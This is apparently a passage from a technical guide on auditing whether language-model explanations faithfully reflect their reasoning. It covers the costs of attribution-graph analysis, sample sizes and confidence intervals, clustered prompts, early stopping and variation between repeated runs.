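| Computing the graph (Yang and colleagues) | 20 minutes | every prompt | 333 GPU-hours, $1,000 |
| Finding examples for its features (Yang and colleagues) | 20 GPU-hours | once per feature | up to 20,000 GPU-hours, $60,000 |
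| Reading the graph (Birardi and Paulo) | 2 hours of an expert's time | every prompt | 2,000 hours |

The $60,000 is an upper limit because the same features recur across graphs. An auditor could probably save more by computing all the graphs first and processing their features together, since most of the work is running the model on the same collection. People would still have to read each graph separately, because even a familiar feature can play a different role in another prompt.

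### Automating the reading

Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features automatically in 2025, but none of their methods produced all the groupings they needed. Three later projects have gone further.

In Birardi and Paulo's method, probe prompting, a language model writes four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". The software records where each feature is most active in these probes, and fixed rules use that pattern to assign the feature a role and a name. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" joins the Texas group, while one that peaks just before the word "capital" joins a group called Say (capital).

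On the Dallas graph, the rules put 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, whereas a human annotator had put 21 features into five. Birardi and Paulo calculate that 53% of the influence from prompt to output flows through the rule-based groups, compared with 30% for the annotator's. The rule-based groups ought to capture more of the influence, though, because they contain more than twenty times as many features.

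A swap test gives a better comparison of the automatic and human feature groups. For each of the 49 states other than Texas, the test suppressed the features for its city, state and capital and amplified those for Dallas, Texas and Austin, in several combinations. The answer changed to Austin for 40 states when the Texas features were grouped automatically and for 38 when people grouped them. Randomly chosen features never changed the answer to Austin.

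Swaps among all 50 states succeeded 72.8% of the time. Birardi and Paulo had developed the rules on state capitals, so they also tried three other subjects. The success rate was about 78% for book authors, 42% for company founders and 19% for painters' first names.

A successful swap shows that the chosen features can push the model towards another answer, but not that every feature has the right name or that the groups fully account for the original answer. Only the Dallas graph had human labels for comparison, and all the tests used short factual prompts on one small model.

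*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so it needs no transcoder. It profiles each neuron by calculating which input tokens activate it and which output tokens it promotes, then groups neurons with similar profiles over a set of prompts. One language model describes each group, and another tries to predict the group's profile from the description alone. A description scores higher when the prediction is closer to the actual profile.

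The tests covered state capitals and prompts that lead the model to give harmful medical advice. For the capitals, the average correlation between predicted and actual effects on the output was 0.81 using automatic descriptions and 0.65 using human ones. For the input tokens, the two kinds of description did about equally well, at 0.77 and 0.78. In the harmful-advice case, the method identified groups of neurons that could be used to steer the model's behaviour.

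A description could have a high correlation and still fail on new prompts, because the second model makes its predictions for the same prompts that the first model used to write it. A person still has to choose the number of groups, so the method isn't fully automatic.

*LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* presents the simplest approach, in which a language model sorts features into groups using their descriptions. On 97 of 100 state-capital prompts, the pipeline recovered a group for the intermediate step, the state. In the other three, the pipeline may have made a mistake, or the target model may have answered without that step. Even when the pipeline found the right group, it may have put other features in the wrong ones.

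The same project annotated 200 graphs for prompts from Wikipedia and had a language model flag the ones worth a human's attention. Nobody knew the correct grouping for these prompts in advance, so the exercise shows that the pipeline runs on ordinary text but not how often it is right.

If a graph has 1,000 features with 30-token descriptions and the model writes 5,000 tokens in reply, this kind of reading would cost about 11 cents per graph at Claude Sonnet 5.5's prices, or $110 for 1,000 graphs. If the model flagged 50 of them, an auditor could spend two hours on each and finish in 100 hours, instead of the 2,000 needed to read all 1,000. The auditor would also need to read a random sample of the other 950 to find out what the flagging misses.

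The main weakness of all three projects is that they rely heavily on state capitals, a task whose intermediate step human readers had already found. An audit would need their methods to work on questions where nobody yet knows how the model reaches the answer.

### Costs paid once

Automatic grouping often requires features that have already been labelled. In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000.

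Most of the saving came from using fewer input tokens to test the labels. In the earlier method, a language model predicted the feature's activity at every token of a text, which took about 24,000 input tokens for five examples. EleutherAI instead asked a model whether each text as a whole contained the feature, which took fewer than 800.

At autumn 2026 prices, the same token counts would cost about $5,900 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and roughly $300 with Claude Haiku 5.5. Labelling all 2.5 million features in the largest public transcoder for Gemma-2-2B would cost about $9,800 with Sonnet. An auditor with few prompts would spend less by labelling only the features that appear in their graphs. Labelling a graph with 1,000 features costs $3.90, so even if no feature appeared in more than one graph, it would take 2,500 graphs to cost as much as labelling every feature in the transcoder.

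Labels that take little compute to produce can be misleading. EleutherAI found a feature that was active on a mix of function words and punctuation marks but made words such as "she" and "her" more likely. A label based only on the texts where the feature was active would have missed this effect.

Training the transcoder is the other large one-time cost. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes about 210 H100-hours for Gemma 2 2B and 3,844 for the 9B version, or $630 and $11,500 at $3 per hour. Spread over 1,000 prompts, that is 63 cents or $11.50 each. Many auditors can avoid this cost because ready-made transcoders exist for several open models, including versions of Gemma 3 with up to 27 billion parameters. But a transcoder imitates one particular model, so if that model is substantially retrained, the auditor may need to train a new transcoder and label its features again.

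## How many prompts are needed?

In the heart-disease example, the auditor found 12 mismatches in 40 checks, and the simple formula put the true rate between about 16% and 44%. A few dozen prompts can show that a model's explanations fail often. It takes hundreds or thousands to measure how often they fail, to compare two models or to find a rare failure.

### An interval for a mismatch rate

The simple formula calculates the standard error from the observed rate, but the spread of the results depends on the true rate, which nobody knows. The Wilson interval gets around this by trying every possible true rate p. It keeps those that satisfy

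|observed rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If p is 20%, the standard error with 40 prompts is 6.3 percentage points, and 1.96 times that is 12.4. The observed 30% is 10 points away, so 20% is inside the interval. If p is 15%, the limit is 11.1 points and the observed rate is 15 points away, so 15% is outside it. The interval runs from about 18% to 45%.

That is close to the simple interval, but the two differ more when mismatches are few. If none of the 40 checks is a mismatch, the simple formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the auditor had proved that the explanations never fail. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 9%.

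Miller recommends the simple formula for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that many test sets are too small for it. They simulated sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true scores and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true score. Even with 100 questions, the simple 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse on smaller sets. Wilson intervals performed well, as did Bayesian intervals based on the initial assumption that every rate is equally likely.

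The two sides agree about sets with thousands of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues deliberately name no size at which the simple formula becomes safe. But a large audit can contain small samples. If 4,000 patient descriptions are split equally among 25 medical specialties, each specialty has 160, and a 30% rate in one specialty is uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way. The Wilson interval is no harder to use than the simple formula, so there is little reason not to use it throughout.

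### Half the error takes four times the prompts

At a rate of 30%, the interval extends about 14 points either side of the estimate with 40 prompts, 4.5 points with 400 and 1.4 points with 4,000. The number of prompts sits under a square root, so halving the error takes four times as many. For a margin of h, the auditor needs

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / h²

That is 323 prompts for a margin of 5 points, 1,291 for 2.5 points and 8,067 for 1 point. At the earlier price of 11.4 cents per check with reasoning, 323 prompts cost $37 and 8,067 cost $920. If an expert spends two hours reading an attribution graph for each verdict, even the 5-point margin takes 646 hours. An auditor who has no estimate of the rate can assume 50%, which requires the most prompts (385 for a margin of 5 points).

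In these formulas n counts usable verdicts, so a cue test with a low yield needs many more prompts.

### Rare failures

If a failure occurs at rate p, the chance that n independent prompts all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures, set this chance to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With no failures in 40 prompts, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 7%, and with none in 4,000 it is about 0.075%. The 7% limit is lower than the Wilson figure of 9% because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. At a rate of 0.075%, a model that answers a million questions could still give 750 bad explanations. The limit also assumes that the judge would have noticed a failure.

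The same formula gives the number of prompts needed to find a failure. If one prompt in 1,000 triggers it, an auditor with 40 prompts has a 4% chance of seeing it at least once. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 prompts.

Estimating how often such a failure occurs is even harder. Four cases in 4,000 prompts give a Wilson interval from 0.04% to 0.26%, so the highest plausible rate is more than six times the lowest. Studying rare failures by random sampling takes many prompts, and an auditor may do better to look where the failures are more likely.

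### Which questions a few dozen prompts can answer

Suppose a developer says that a model's explanations fail at most 5% of the time, but there are 12 mismatches in 40 independent checks. If the developer were right, the chance of finding 12 or more would be less than one in a million. Forty prompts are therefore enough to reject the claim, even though they only narrow the true rate to between 18% and 45%.

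Forty prompts per model are far too few to compare two models. If one model has 12 mismatches in 40 prompts and another has 8 in a different 40, the difference is 10 percentage points, with a standard error of 9.6. The second model could be much more faithful than the first or somewhat less faithful.

The table gives approximate numbers for independent prompts and a true rate of 30%, unless it states another.

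| Question | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Is the rate above 10%? (80% chance of showing it) | 25 |
| What is the rate, within 5 points? | 320 |
| What is the rate, within 1 point? | 8,100 |
| Is one model's rate of 30% higher than another's 25%? (80% chance of showing it) | 1,250 per model |
| Does a failure that affects 1 prompt in 1,000 exist? (95% chance of seeing it) | 3,000 |

### Prompts made from one template

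Patient descriptions made from one template are not independent samples. If a model's explanation misstates the reasons for its answer on one description, it may well do so on another that differs only in the patient's age and cholesterol.

Suppose the 40 original descriptions came from 10 templates with four variants each. Three templates produced a mismatch on every variant and the other seven produced none, so the total is still 12 of 40. In effect the auditor has made only 10 observations. Miller's clustered standard error allows for this:

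clustered SE = √(SE² + S/n²)

Each mismatch scores 1, every other verdict scores 0, and a prompt's deviation is its score minus the overall rate. S is the sum of the products of the deviations for every two prompts that share a template, counting each pair in both orders. Here S is 25.2, which raises the standard error from 7.2 to 14.5 points, the same as 10 independent prompts would give. If variants of a template behaved no more alike than other prompts, S would be close to zero and the standard error would hardly change.

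Miller found that this correction multiplied the standard error by 1.10 on one real reading-comprehension test and by 3.05 on another, which has many questions about each text.

A clustered bootstrap is an alternative. The auditor draws templates at random with replacement, keeps all the prompts from each one drawn, and recalculates the mismatch rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions this way because paraphrases of one question are not independent. Repeated runs of a prompt also form a cluster. Jack, Lehman and colleagues studied which brands AI assistants recommend in *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026), partly with 50 prompts and 750 runs per model configuration. They resampled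 the 50 prompts because Wilson intervals that counted every observation separately were too narrow.

For planning, it helps to have a formula that works before the results are in. The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per template, and ρ is the share of the variation in verdicts that lies between templates. ρ is 0 if verdicts on prompts from the same template are no more alike than verdicts on other prompts, and 1 if prompts from the same template always get the same verdict.

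If 4,000 prompts come from 100 templates with 40 variants each, and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 39 × 0.2 = 8.8. The prompts are then equivalent to about 4,000/8.8 = 455 independent ones, and the margin grows from 1.4 to 4.2 points. Doubling the variants to 80 per template doubles the cost but raises the equivalent number of independent prompts only from 455 to 476. Using 200 templates with 20 variants each raises that number to 833 and costs no more than the original plan.

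*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested such predictions on school mathematics problems made from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when they all came from 10 templates. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. The value of ρ was about 0.74. At that value, the 4,000 prompts in the example would give only as much precision as 134 independent prompts.

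Explanation audits may have a different ρ, because Qiu measured whether answers were correct and averaged 16 attempts at each mathematics problem. ρ was only about 0.04 for programming tasks that were attempted once each and grouped by software project. An auditor has to estimate ρ for the model and prompts being audited, and Qiu recommends a trial with several prompts from each of at least 15 templates.

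The trial is also useful afterwards, for adjusting the interval around the score. With only 10 templates, a clustered bootstrap interval contained the true score 85% of the time, because 10 templates give little information about how much templates vary. Multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect, with ρ taken from the trial, raised this to at least 93%. This method assumes that ρ is the same for all templates, but *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) notes that some groups of questions may be much more repetitive than others. Miller's formula works directly from the results and doesn't need that assumption.

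### Comparing two models on the same prompts

Some prompts are hard to explain faithfully whichever model answers them. If two models get different prompts, one may do worse simply because its prompts were harder. If they get the same prompts, the auditor can subtract one model's verdict from the other's on each prompt, and the shared difficulty cancels out. The variance of the difference is then

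Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

where the covariance is large if the models tend to fail on the same prompts.

Suppose both models produce mismatches on 17.5% of prompts, only model A on another 12.5%, and only model B on another 7.5%. Their rates are 30% and 25%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d, the auditor needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / d²

With separate prompts, the variance is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.3975, so each model needs about 1,250 prompts. With shared prompts, the covariance is 0.175 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.1, which reduces the variance to 0.1975, so about 620 prompts are enough. The saving depends entirely on how much the models' failures overlap. If the failures were unrelated, pairing would not change the number of prompts needed.

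Pairing works better for counterfactual edits than for cue tests, where a prompt is usable only if the hint changed the model's answer. If hints change each of two models' answers on 20% of prompts, and the two sets of prompts are independent, only 4% of prompts are usable for both models.

Comparing many models also produces false positives. The 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested form 153 pairs, so even if all 18 were equally faithful, about eight pairs would differ significantly at the 5% level by chance. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* extends Miller's paired method to more than two models, so an auditor can first test whether any of them differ.

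### Ratios with a small denominator

The NSG divides by the number of errors a predictor makes without the explanation. Mayne and colleagues warn that its variance grows when the predictor is so accurate that this number is small.

The precision of the NSG depends on the number of errors the predictor makes, so even 1,000 forecasts can give an imprecise estimate if few are wrong. Suppose a predictor gets 200 of 1,000 forecasts wrong, and the explanations correct 60 of those errors and introduce 20 new ones. That removes a net 40 errors, so the NSG is 20%, with a 95% interval of about 8 points either way. If a better predictor gets only 50 wrong, and the explanations correct 15 and introduce 5, the NSG is again 20%, but the margin is about 15 points. With 10 errors, 3 corrected and 1 introduced, the margin is about 35 points, and the result could easily be negative.

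An auditor could choose a weaker predictor to leave more room for improvement, but the NSG would then measure how much the explanations help that predictor. It is safer to collect more prompts and report the plain gain in accuracy beside the ratio.

Ratios are even less stable when the auditor calculates one for every prompt and averages them. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupt a step in a model's reasoning and measure how far its preference for the right answer falls, as a percentage of the original preference. They exclude cases with an original preference below 0.000001, but a preference of 0.01 that falls by 0.5 still scores 5,000%. One such case among 100 raises the average by 50 percentage points. The NSG is less vulnerable because it adds up all the forecasts before dividing.

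### Looking at results as they arrive

Stopping as soon as the results look conclusive can save money, but it raises the chance of a false result. Suppose an auditor is testing whether the mismatch rate differs from 25%, and the true rate is exactly 25%. A single 95% interval after 4,000 prompts would wrongly exclude 25% about 5% of the time. If the auditor instead computes the interval after every 400 prompts and stops as soon as it excludes 25%, the chance of a false result rises to about 19%. If the auditor computes it after every 40 prompts, the chance is about 37%.

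This happens because the running estimate fluctuates as prompts are added, and each look is another chance to see it far from the true value. Stopping at that moment also exaggerates the size of the effect. The first look can be a notebook experiment. A researcher who publishes if 40 prompts give a striking result, and runs more if they don't, is also letting the data decide when to stop.

The simplest remedy is to fix the number of prompts in advance. Another is to use a confidence sequence, which *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines as a series of intervals that are all valid simultaneously. An ordinary 95% interval has at most a 5% chance of missing the true rate, but only at one sample size chosen beforehand. For a 95% confidence sequence, the chance that one or more of its intervals miss the true rate is at most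 5%, so the auditor can check the results after every prompt and stop for any reason.

*CELEUS* (2026) builds such intervals from imaginary bets. To test whether the true rate could be 20%, the auditor starts with a capital of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 after each mismatch and by 0.875 after any other verdict. If the rate is 20%, the bet is fair, because 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1. The capital in a fair bet has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, so if it does, the auditor can rule out 20%. If the true rate is 30%, this typically takes a little over 100 prompts. Running such bets for every possible rate, in both directions, leaves an interval of rates not yet ruled out.

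Allowing the auditor to stop early makes the intervals wider. At a rate of 30%, a standard construction tuned to be narrowest at 4,000 prompts gives a margin of about 2.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for an ordinary interval. An auditor who expects to use all 4,000 prompts is better off with an ordinary interval.

Newer methods recover some of the loss by choosing which cases to judge. *CELEUS* reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer judged cases than competing methods. But it runs the target model on the whole pool first, so it reduces the number of verdicts, not the number of model answers. Needing fewer verdicts helps most when people do the judging. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, combined machine labels with selected human ones and needed about 870 human labels for an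 interval 10 points wide, compared with 1,100 for the best competing method.

A third approach stops when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that stops once a Bayesian interval is narrower than a chosen width. In three tests with right-or-wrong scores, it would have saved 59% to 84% of about 2,000 planned runs and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 points. The tests compared each shortened evaluation with the full one, but did not measure how often the interval contained the true score. *CELEUS* says this guarantee can fail when an auditor uses repeatedly updated intervals to decide when to stop.

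The method also needs prompts in random order, since the first few hundred might otherwise all concern one topic. A run of early passes can make the interval narrow before a rare failure appears. To guard against this, Pilditch's software treats the interval as five times wider when the estimated rate is below 1%. It makes no such adjustment when the rate is near 100%, so an auditor looking for rare mismatches should score a mismatch as 1 and a match as 0.

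## How much does the score change when the same model is run again?

An auditor who repeats an audit on the same 4,000 prompts will probably get a slightly different mismatch rate, and the verdicts on some prompts will change. The model may have picked different words at random, or rounding differences may have changed its choice between words that were almost equally likely. The provider may also have changed the model between runs, or the auditor may have worded the request for an explanation differently. Extra runs average out the effects of random word choice and rounding, but they don't remove the effect of a changed model or request.

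### Random word choice

A model gives every possible next token a score, then draws one token at random, with better odds for higher scores. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes how a setting called temperature controls this draw. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, give the formula, where y is a token's score and T is the temperature:

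probability of token i = exp(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ/T)

Suppose a model reads a patient description and gives "yes" a score of 2 and "no" a score of 1. It then answers "yes" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5 and 99% at 0.2. At temperature 0 it always picks the token with the highest score.

Lowering the temperature makes an audit easier to repeat, but it can change the result. At temperature zero, the auditor would see only "yes" and the reasons for it, while 27% of users at temperature 1 would get "no" and a different explanation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that lowering the temperature changes the expected score, unlike averaging over runs.

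GPT-5 has no temperature setting, so *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) measured its variation by running it three times. The model wrote test cases for 43 software requirements, and about 96% of the test cases were valid in each run. The results for individual requirements varied more, with only 33 of the 43 getting the same number of valid cases all three times.

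### Differences at temperature zero

Models often produce different text from the same prompt even at temperature zero, when the text should always be the same. Atil and colleagues ran five models from 2023 and 2024 on eight multiple-choice tasks, ten times each, at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5% to 15% between the best run and the worst.

Single answers were even less stable. GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs on only half of 100 college mathematics questions, and it didn't write the same text every time on any of them. It got 88 of the questions right at least once and 44 right every time. On a simpler task about following directions, it gave the same answer all ten times on 99.6% of questions, but the text was identical on only 46%. Longer responses tended to vary more, which is a problem for audits of explanations and chains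 of thought.

*An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (2023) also found variation at temperature zero, and lists rounding among the suspected causes. A computer that keeps three digits calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds away each 0.4, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101. Servers often process several customers' requests together, and the mix of requests can change the order of the additions. The resulting difference is tiny, but it can change which of two tokens with almost equal scores the model picks, and the rest of the text may then diverge.

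Atil and colleagues suspect that such time-saving methods cause the variation, though they could not inspect the providers' servers. When they ran Llama 3 8B on their own GPUs without these methods, the results were identical every time. An auditor who hosts the target model can do the same, but will pay for more computing time. The result will be easier to reproduce, but users might still get other answers.

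### Updates to a hosted model

A provider can update a model, or the software that runs it, without changing the model's name. If an auditor runs half the prompts in March and the other half in June, the combined mismatch rate may describe neither version. Repeating every prompt ten times in one afternoon won't reveal an update made between those months.

The auditor can request a fixed version of the model where the provider offers one, and record the date of every run. Rerunning the same set of prompts at regular intervals also helps. If the prompts, settings and judge have stayed the same, a shift in the score larger than the usual run-to-run variation suggests that something has changed on the provider's side.

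### Rewording the request

Mayne and colleagues tried three versions of their prompts on Qwen3-32B, using three of their datasets. For heart disease, they addressed the model as a diagnosis assistant, a physician or a cardiologist, and kept the answer format the same. The NSG was 27.4%, 29.9% and 26.3%. The standard deviation of these results is 1.8 percentage points, no larger than each result's standard error, so there is no sign that the wording mattered. But they changed only the role, and rewording the request for an explanation might have had a larger effect.

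Larger changes to the prompt do alter explanations. In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked models whether two database records described the same thing, such as a camera, and how much each field had contributed to the answer. They compared the field rankings produced by a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning and a request with ten worked examples.

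The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of fields that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With five fields there are ten pairs, so a tau of 0.6 means the rankings agree on eight pairs and disagree on two. ChatGPT-5 averaged about 0.6. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.1 8B, tau was often between 0 and 0.5, so which fields supposedly mattered most depended heavily on how the researchers asked.

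Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that asking for an explanation may change the answer being explained. Removing a comma can sometimes change it too. If all 4,000 prompts use the same wording, adding prompts or runs will not average out the effect of that wording. The auditor should use the wording that users will encounter. If users will ask in many ways, the auditor can divide the prompts at random among several wordings.

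### Standard deviations over repeated runs

Teofili and colleagues repeated each experiment five times at temperature zero. For every measure and method, the standard deviation was less than 5% of the average. For a mismatch rate of 30%, that would be less than 1.5 percentage points. This is consistent with the weak agreement between rankings, because the repeats used the same prompt and measured variation in average scores, not in individual explanations.

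In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) put six worked examples with explanations into each prompt and measured how often the model then answered new questions correctly. When the model had written the explanations itself, the standard deviation of its accuracy over five runs was 0.7 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the dataset. With explanations by GPT-4o-mini, it was 0.3 to 1.5 points. Self-explanations seem to make accuracy vary more between runs, but these figures don't measure how faithful the explanations are.

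Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true value could be 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one, so with an observed value of 4.5 points, it could be between about 3 and 13. Repeating an experiment on the same prompts also can't show how much the score would change with different prompts.

### Separating the two kinds of variance

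Suppose 40% of the prompts in a population never produce a mismatch, and the other 60% produce one in half of all runs. The mismatch rate is 30%. Its variance has two parts:

- Between-prompt variance measures how far each prompt's true rate is from the average: 0.4 × (0 − 0.3)² + 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.06.
- Run-to-run variance measures how much the verdicts on one prompt vary, averaged over all prompts: 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15.

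For N prompts with K independent runs each, the law of total variance gives

variance of the measured rate = (between-prompt variance + run-to-run variance / K) / N

The standard error is the square root of this variance. With one run per prompt, the variance is 0.21/N, the same as p(1 − p)/N at a rate of 30%. The ordinary interval over prompts therefore already includes run-to-run variation, and adding it again would count it twice.

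With 4,000 prompts, running each prompt once gives a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points either way. Running each ten times reduces the margin to 0.85 points, and even unlimited runs would leave it at 0.76, because the score still depends on which prompts were chosen. Running 40,000 prompts once each takes the same number of runs as running 4,000 prompts ten times each, but reduces the margin to 0.45 points.

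The formula also shows that the spread between repeated audits can understate the standard error. If each audit averaged ten runs of the same 4,000 prompts, the results would typically vary by only 0.2 points, but the standard error would be 0.4. Wang criticises benchmarks that claim to measure a general ability but report only the spread.

Repeating the same prompts makes it easier to detect updates to a model, because the variance between prompts cancels out. With 200 prompts run ten times each on two dates, the difference between the dates has a standard error of √(2 × 0.15 / 2,000), or 1.2 points. That gives an 80% chance of detecting a shift of about 3.4 points. At $0.014 per check, each round costs $28.

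### Which part is larger?

Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests with right and wrong answers. At temperatures between 0.7 and 1, run-to-run variation usually added more uncertainty to the difference between two models' scores than the choice of questions did. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems that the models attempted about 1,000 times each, the standard error from the choice of problems was typically less than half that from the runs. On CRUXEval, a test of understanding code, run-to-run variation was the larger source of uncertainty at temperature 0.8 but not at 0.2, though the total uncertainty was nearly the same at both temperatures.

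Averaging over runs can make a comparison much more sensitive. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, the scores of two models that answer each problem once must differ by about 11 percentage points to be significantly different in an unpaired test. If the auditor pairs the models' results on each problem and averages over many runs, a difference of 2 to 4 points is enough.

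Run-to-run variation is relatively large in these comparisons partly because pairing cancels out the difficulty that both models share. Nothing cancels this way in a single model's score. Wang uses a simple probability distribution for how difficulty varies between questions, under which a single model's run-to-run variance equals its variance between questions. At a mismatch rate of 30%, each would be 0.105. All of Wang's data come from tests of correctness, though, so the split may be different for explanation audits.

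An auditor can estimate both variances with a trial that runs each prompt a few times. The variance of the prompts' average scores overstates the between-prompt variance, because each average still contains some noise from the runs. With five runs per prompt, the example would give 0.06 + 0.15/5 = 0.09 instead of 0.06. To correct for this, the auditor has to subtract the estimated run-to-run variance divided by the number of runs per prompt. When Wang left out this correction in a paired comparison on MATH500, the estimate was off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

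Calculating the run-to-run variance separately for each prompt and averaging the results also gives a more precise estimate than comparing each run's overall score. In Wang's simulated example with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from overall scores had about 500 times the variance of the per-prompt estimate.

### How many runs per prompt?

More runs per prompt leave less money for new prompts. Let *a* be the cost of obtaining a prompt and *c* the cost of one run, which here means repeating the whole check. The total cost is N × (a + cK), so for a fixed budget the variance is proportional to

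(between-prompt variance + run-to-run variance / K) × (a + cK)

Multiplying this out gives four terms. Two don't depend on K. Of the others, between-prompt variance × cK grows with K, and run-to-run variance × a/K shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

best K = √[(cost per prompt / cost per run) × (run-to-run variance / between-prompt variance)]

Suppose a person who earns $30 an hour takes a minute to write each prompt, so each prompt costs $0.50. A check with two short answers and a verdict costs $0.014. If the run-to-run variance is 0.15 and the between-prompt variance is 0.06, the best number of runs per prompt, K, is √((0.50/0.014) × (0.15/0.06)), or about 9.

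The table shows what the auditor could do with $2,056, enough for 4,000 prompts with one run each.

| Runs per prompt | Prompts | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 3,793 | 1.06 |
| 9 | 3,284 | 0.95 |
| 30 | 2,235 | 1.06 |

Any number of runs (K) from 5 to 20 reaches a given precision for at most 10% more money than the best K. If the two variances were swapped, the best K would be about 4. With the original variances, the best K would be about 3 if the model also wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, which would raise the price of a check to $0.114.

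When prompts are free, as when a program draws them from a large log, the formula gives zero, and the nearest possible choice is one run. For a fixed total number of runs, the variance is

(K × between-prompt variance + run-to-run variance) / total runs

which always grows with K. One run per prompt is therefore best if the auditor only wants the average and has plenty of prompts. But prompts that cost nothing to write may still cost money to screen. In the earlier example of a cue test with a 5% yield, each usable case cost about $2.20. An auditor who wants to know which particular prompts cause trouble also needs repeated runs.

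### What 30 runs can detect

Comparing a model's answers before and after an edit to the prompt is unreliable if each version is run only once. Suppose the model answers "yes" for a patient 80% of the time, whatever the patient's age. Two runs will then disagree in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases, so an explanation that says age decided the answer will wrongly pass the check about a third of the time. In a test that inserts a word, a random change in the answer can also be counted as a mismatch if the explanation doesn't mention the word.

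Running the original prompt twice shows how often the answer changes without any edit. Whether the edit had an effect on a particular prompt can be checked by running both versions many times and comparing how often each answer appears.

Karvonen and colleagues ran each version 30 times. With that many runs, the difference between two rates near 50% has a standard error of √(2 × 0.25 / 30), or about 13 percentage points. A change has to be about 35 points, for example from 32% to 67%, to have an 80% chance of being significant at the 5% level. A behaviour that starts at 5% would have to reach about 33%. Detecting a 20-point change near 50% takes about 97 runs of each version, and a 10-point change takes about 390.

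Thirty runs are enough for the large effects that Karvonen and colleagues were looking for. If an edit has no effect on a behaviour that occurs half the time, the measured rate will change by 50 percentage points or more in only about one in 7,000 comparisons. But an edit with a true effect of exactly 50 points will show a smaller effect nearly half the time.

These limits apply to conclusions about a single prompt. Over 1,000 prompts with 30 runs of each version, run-to-run variation adds only about 0.4 points to the standard error of the average change. Auditors can therefore establish that a type of edit has a small average effect even if they can't tell which prompts it affected.

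### The objection from nondeterminism

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests, many of which change the input and compare the outputs, are unsuitable for self-explanations for three reasons, one of which is nondeterminism. Such tests assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg had identified. But one model can answer the same prompt differently from run to run, so a changed answer is weak evidence that the edit changed the reasoning.

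This is a strong objection to comparing single runs, but a weaker one to comparing rates. A model that says "yes" in 80% of runs before an edit and 20% afterward has clearly responded to the edit. The objection could still matter a great deal if randomness caused most of the apparent unfaithfulness, and Mayne and colleagues tested whether it did.

Researchers ran Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B many times on every question the predictors had to forecast. They then considered a hypothetical predictor that always forecasts the model's most common answer to each question. If a model answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time, this predictor is right 80% of the time, and no other single-answer forecast could do better. Its accuracy sets an upper limit on the NSG.

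| | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| Accuracy with explanations | 81.4% | 81.1% |
| Accuracy with perfect knowledge (calculated from the ceiling) | 93.6% | 97.4% |
| Measured NSG | 35.6% | 34.9% |
| Highest possible NSG | 77.8% | 91.0% |

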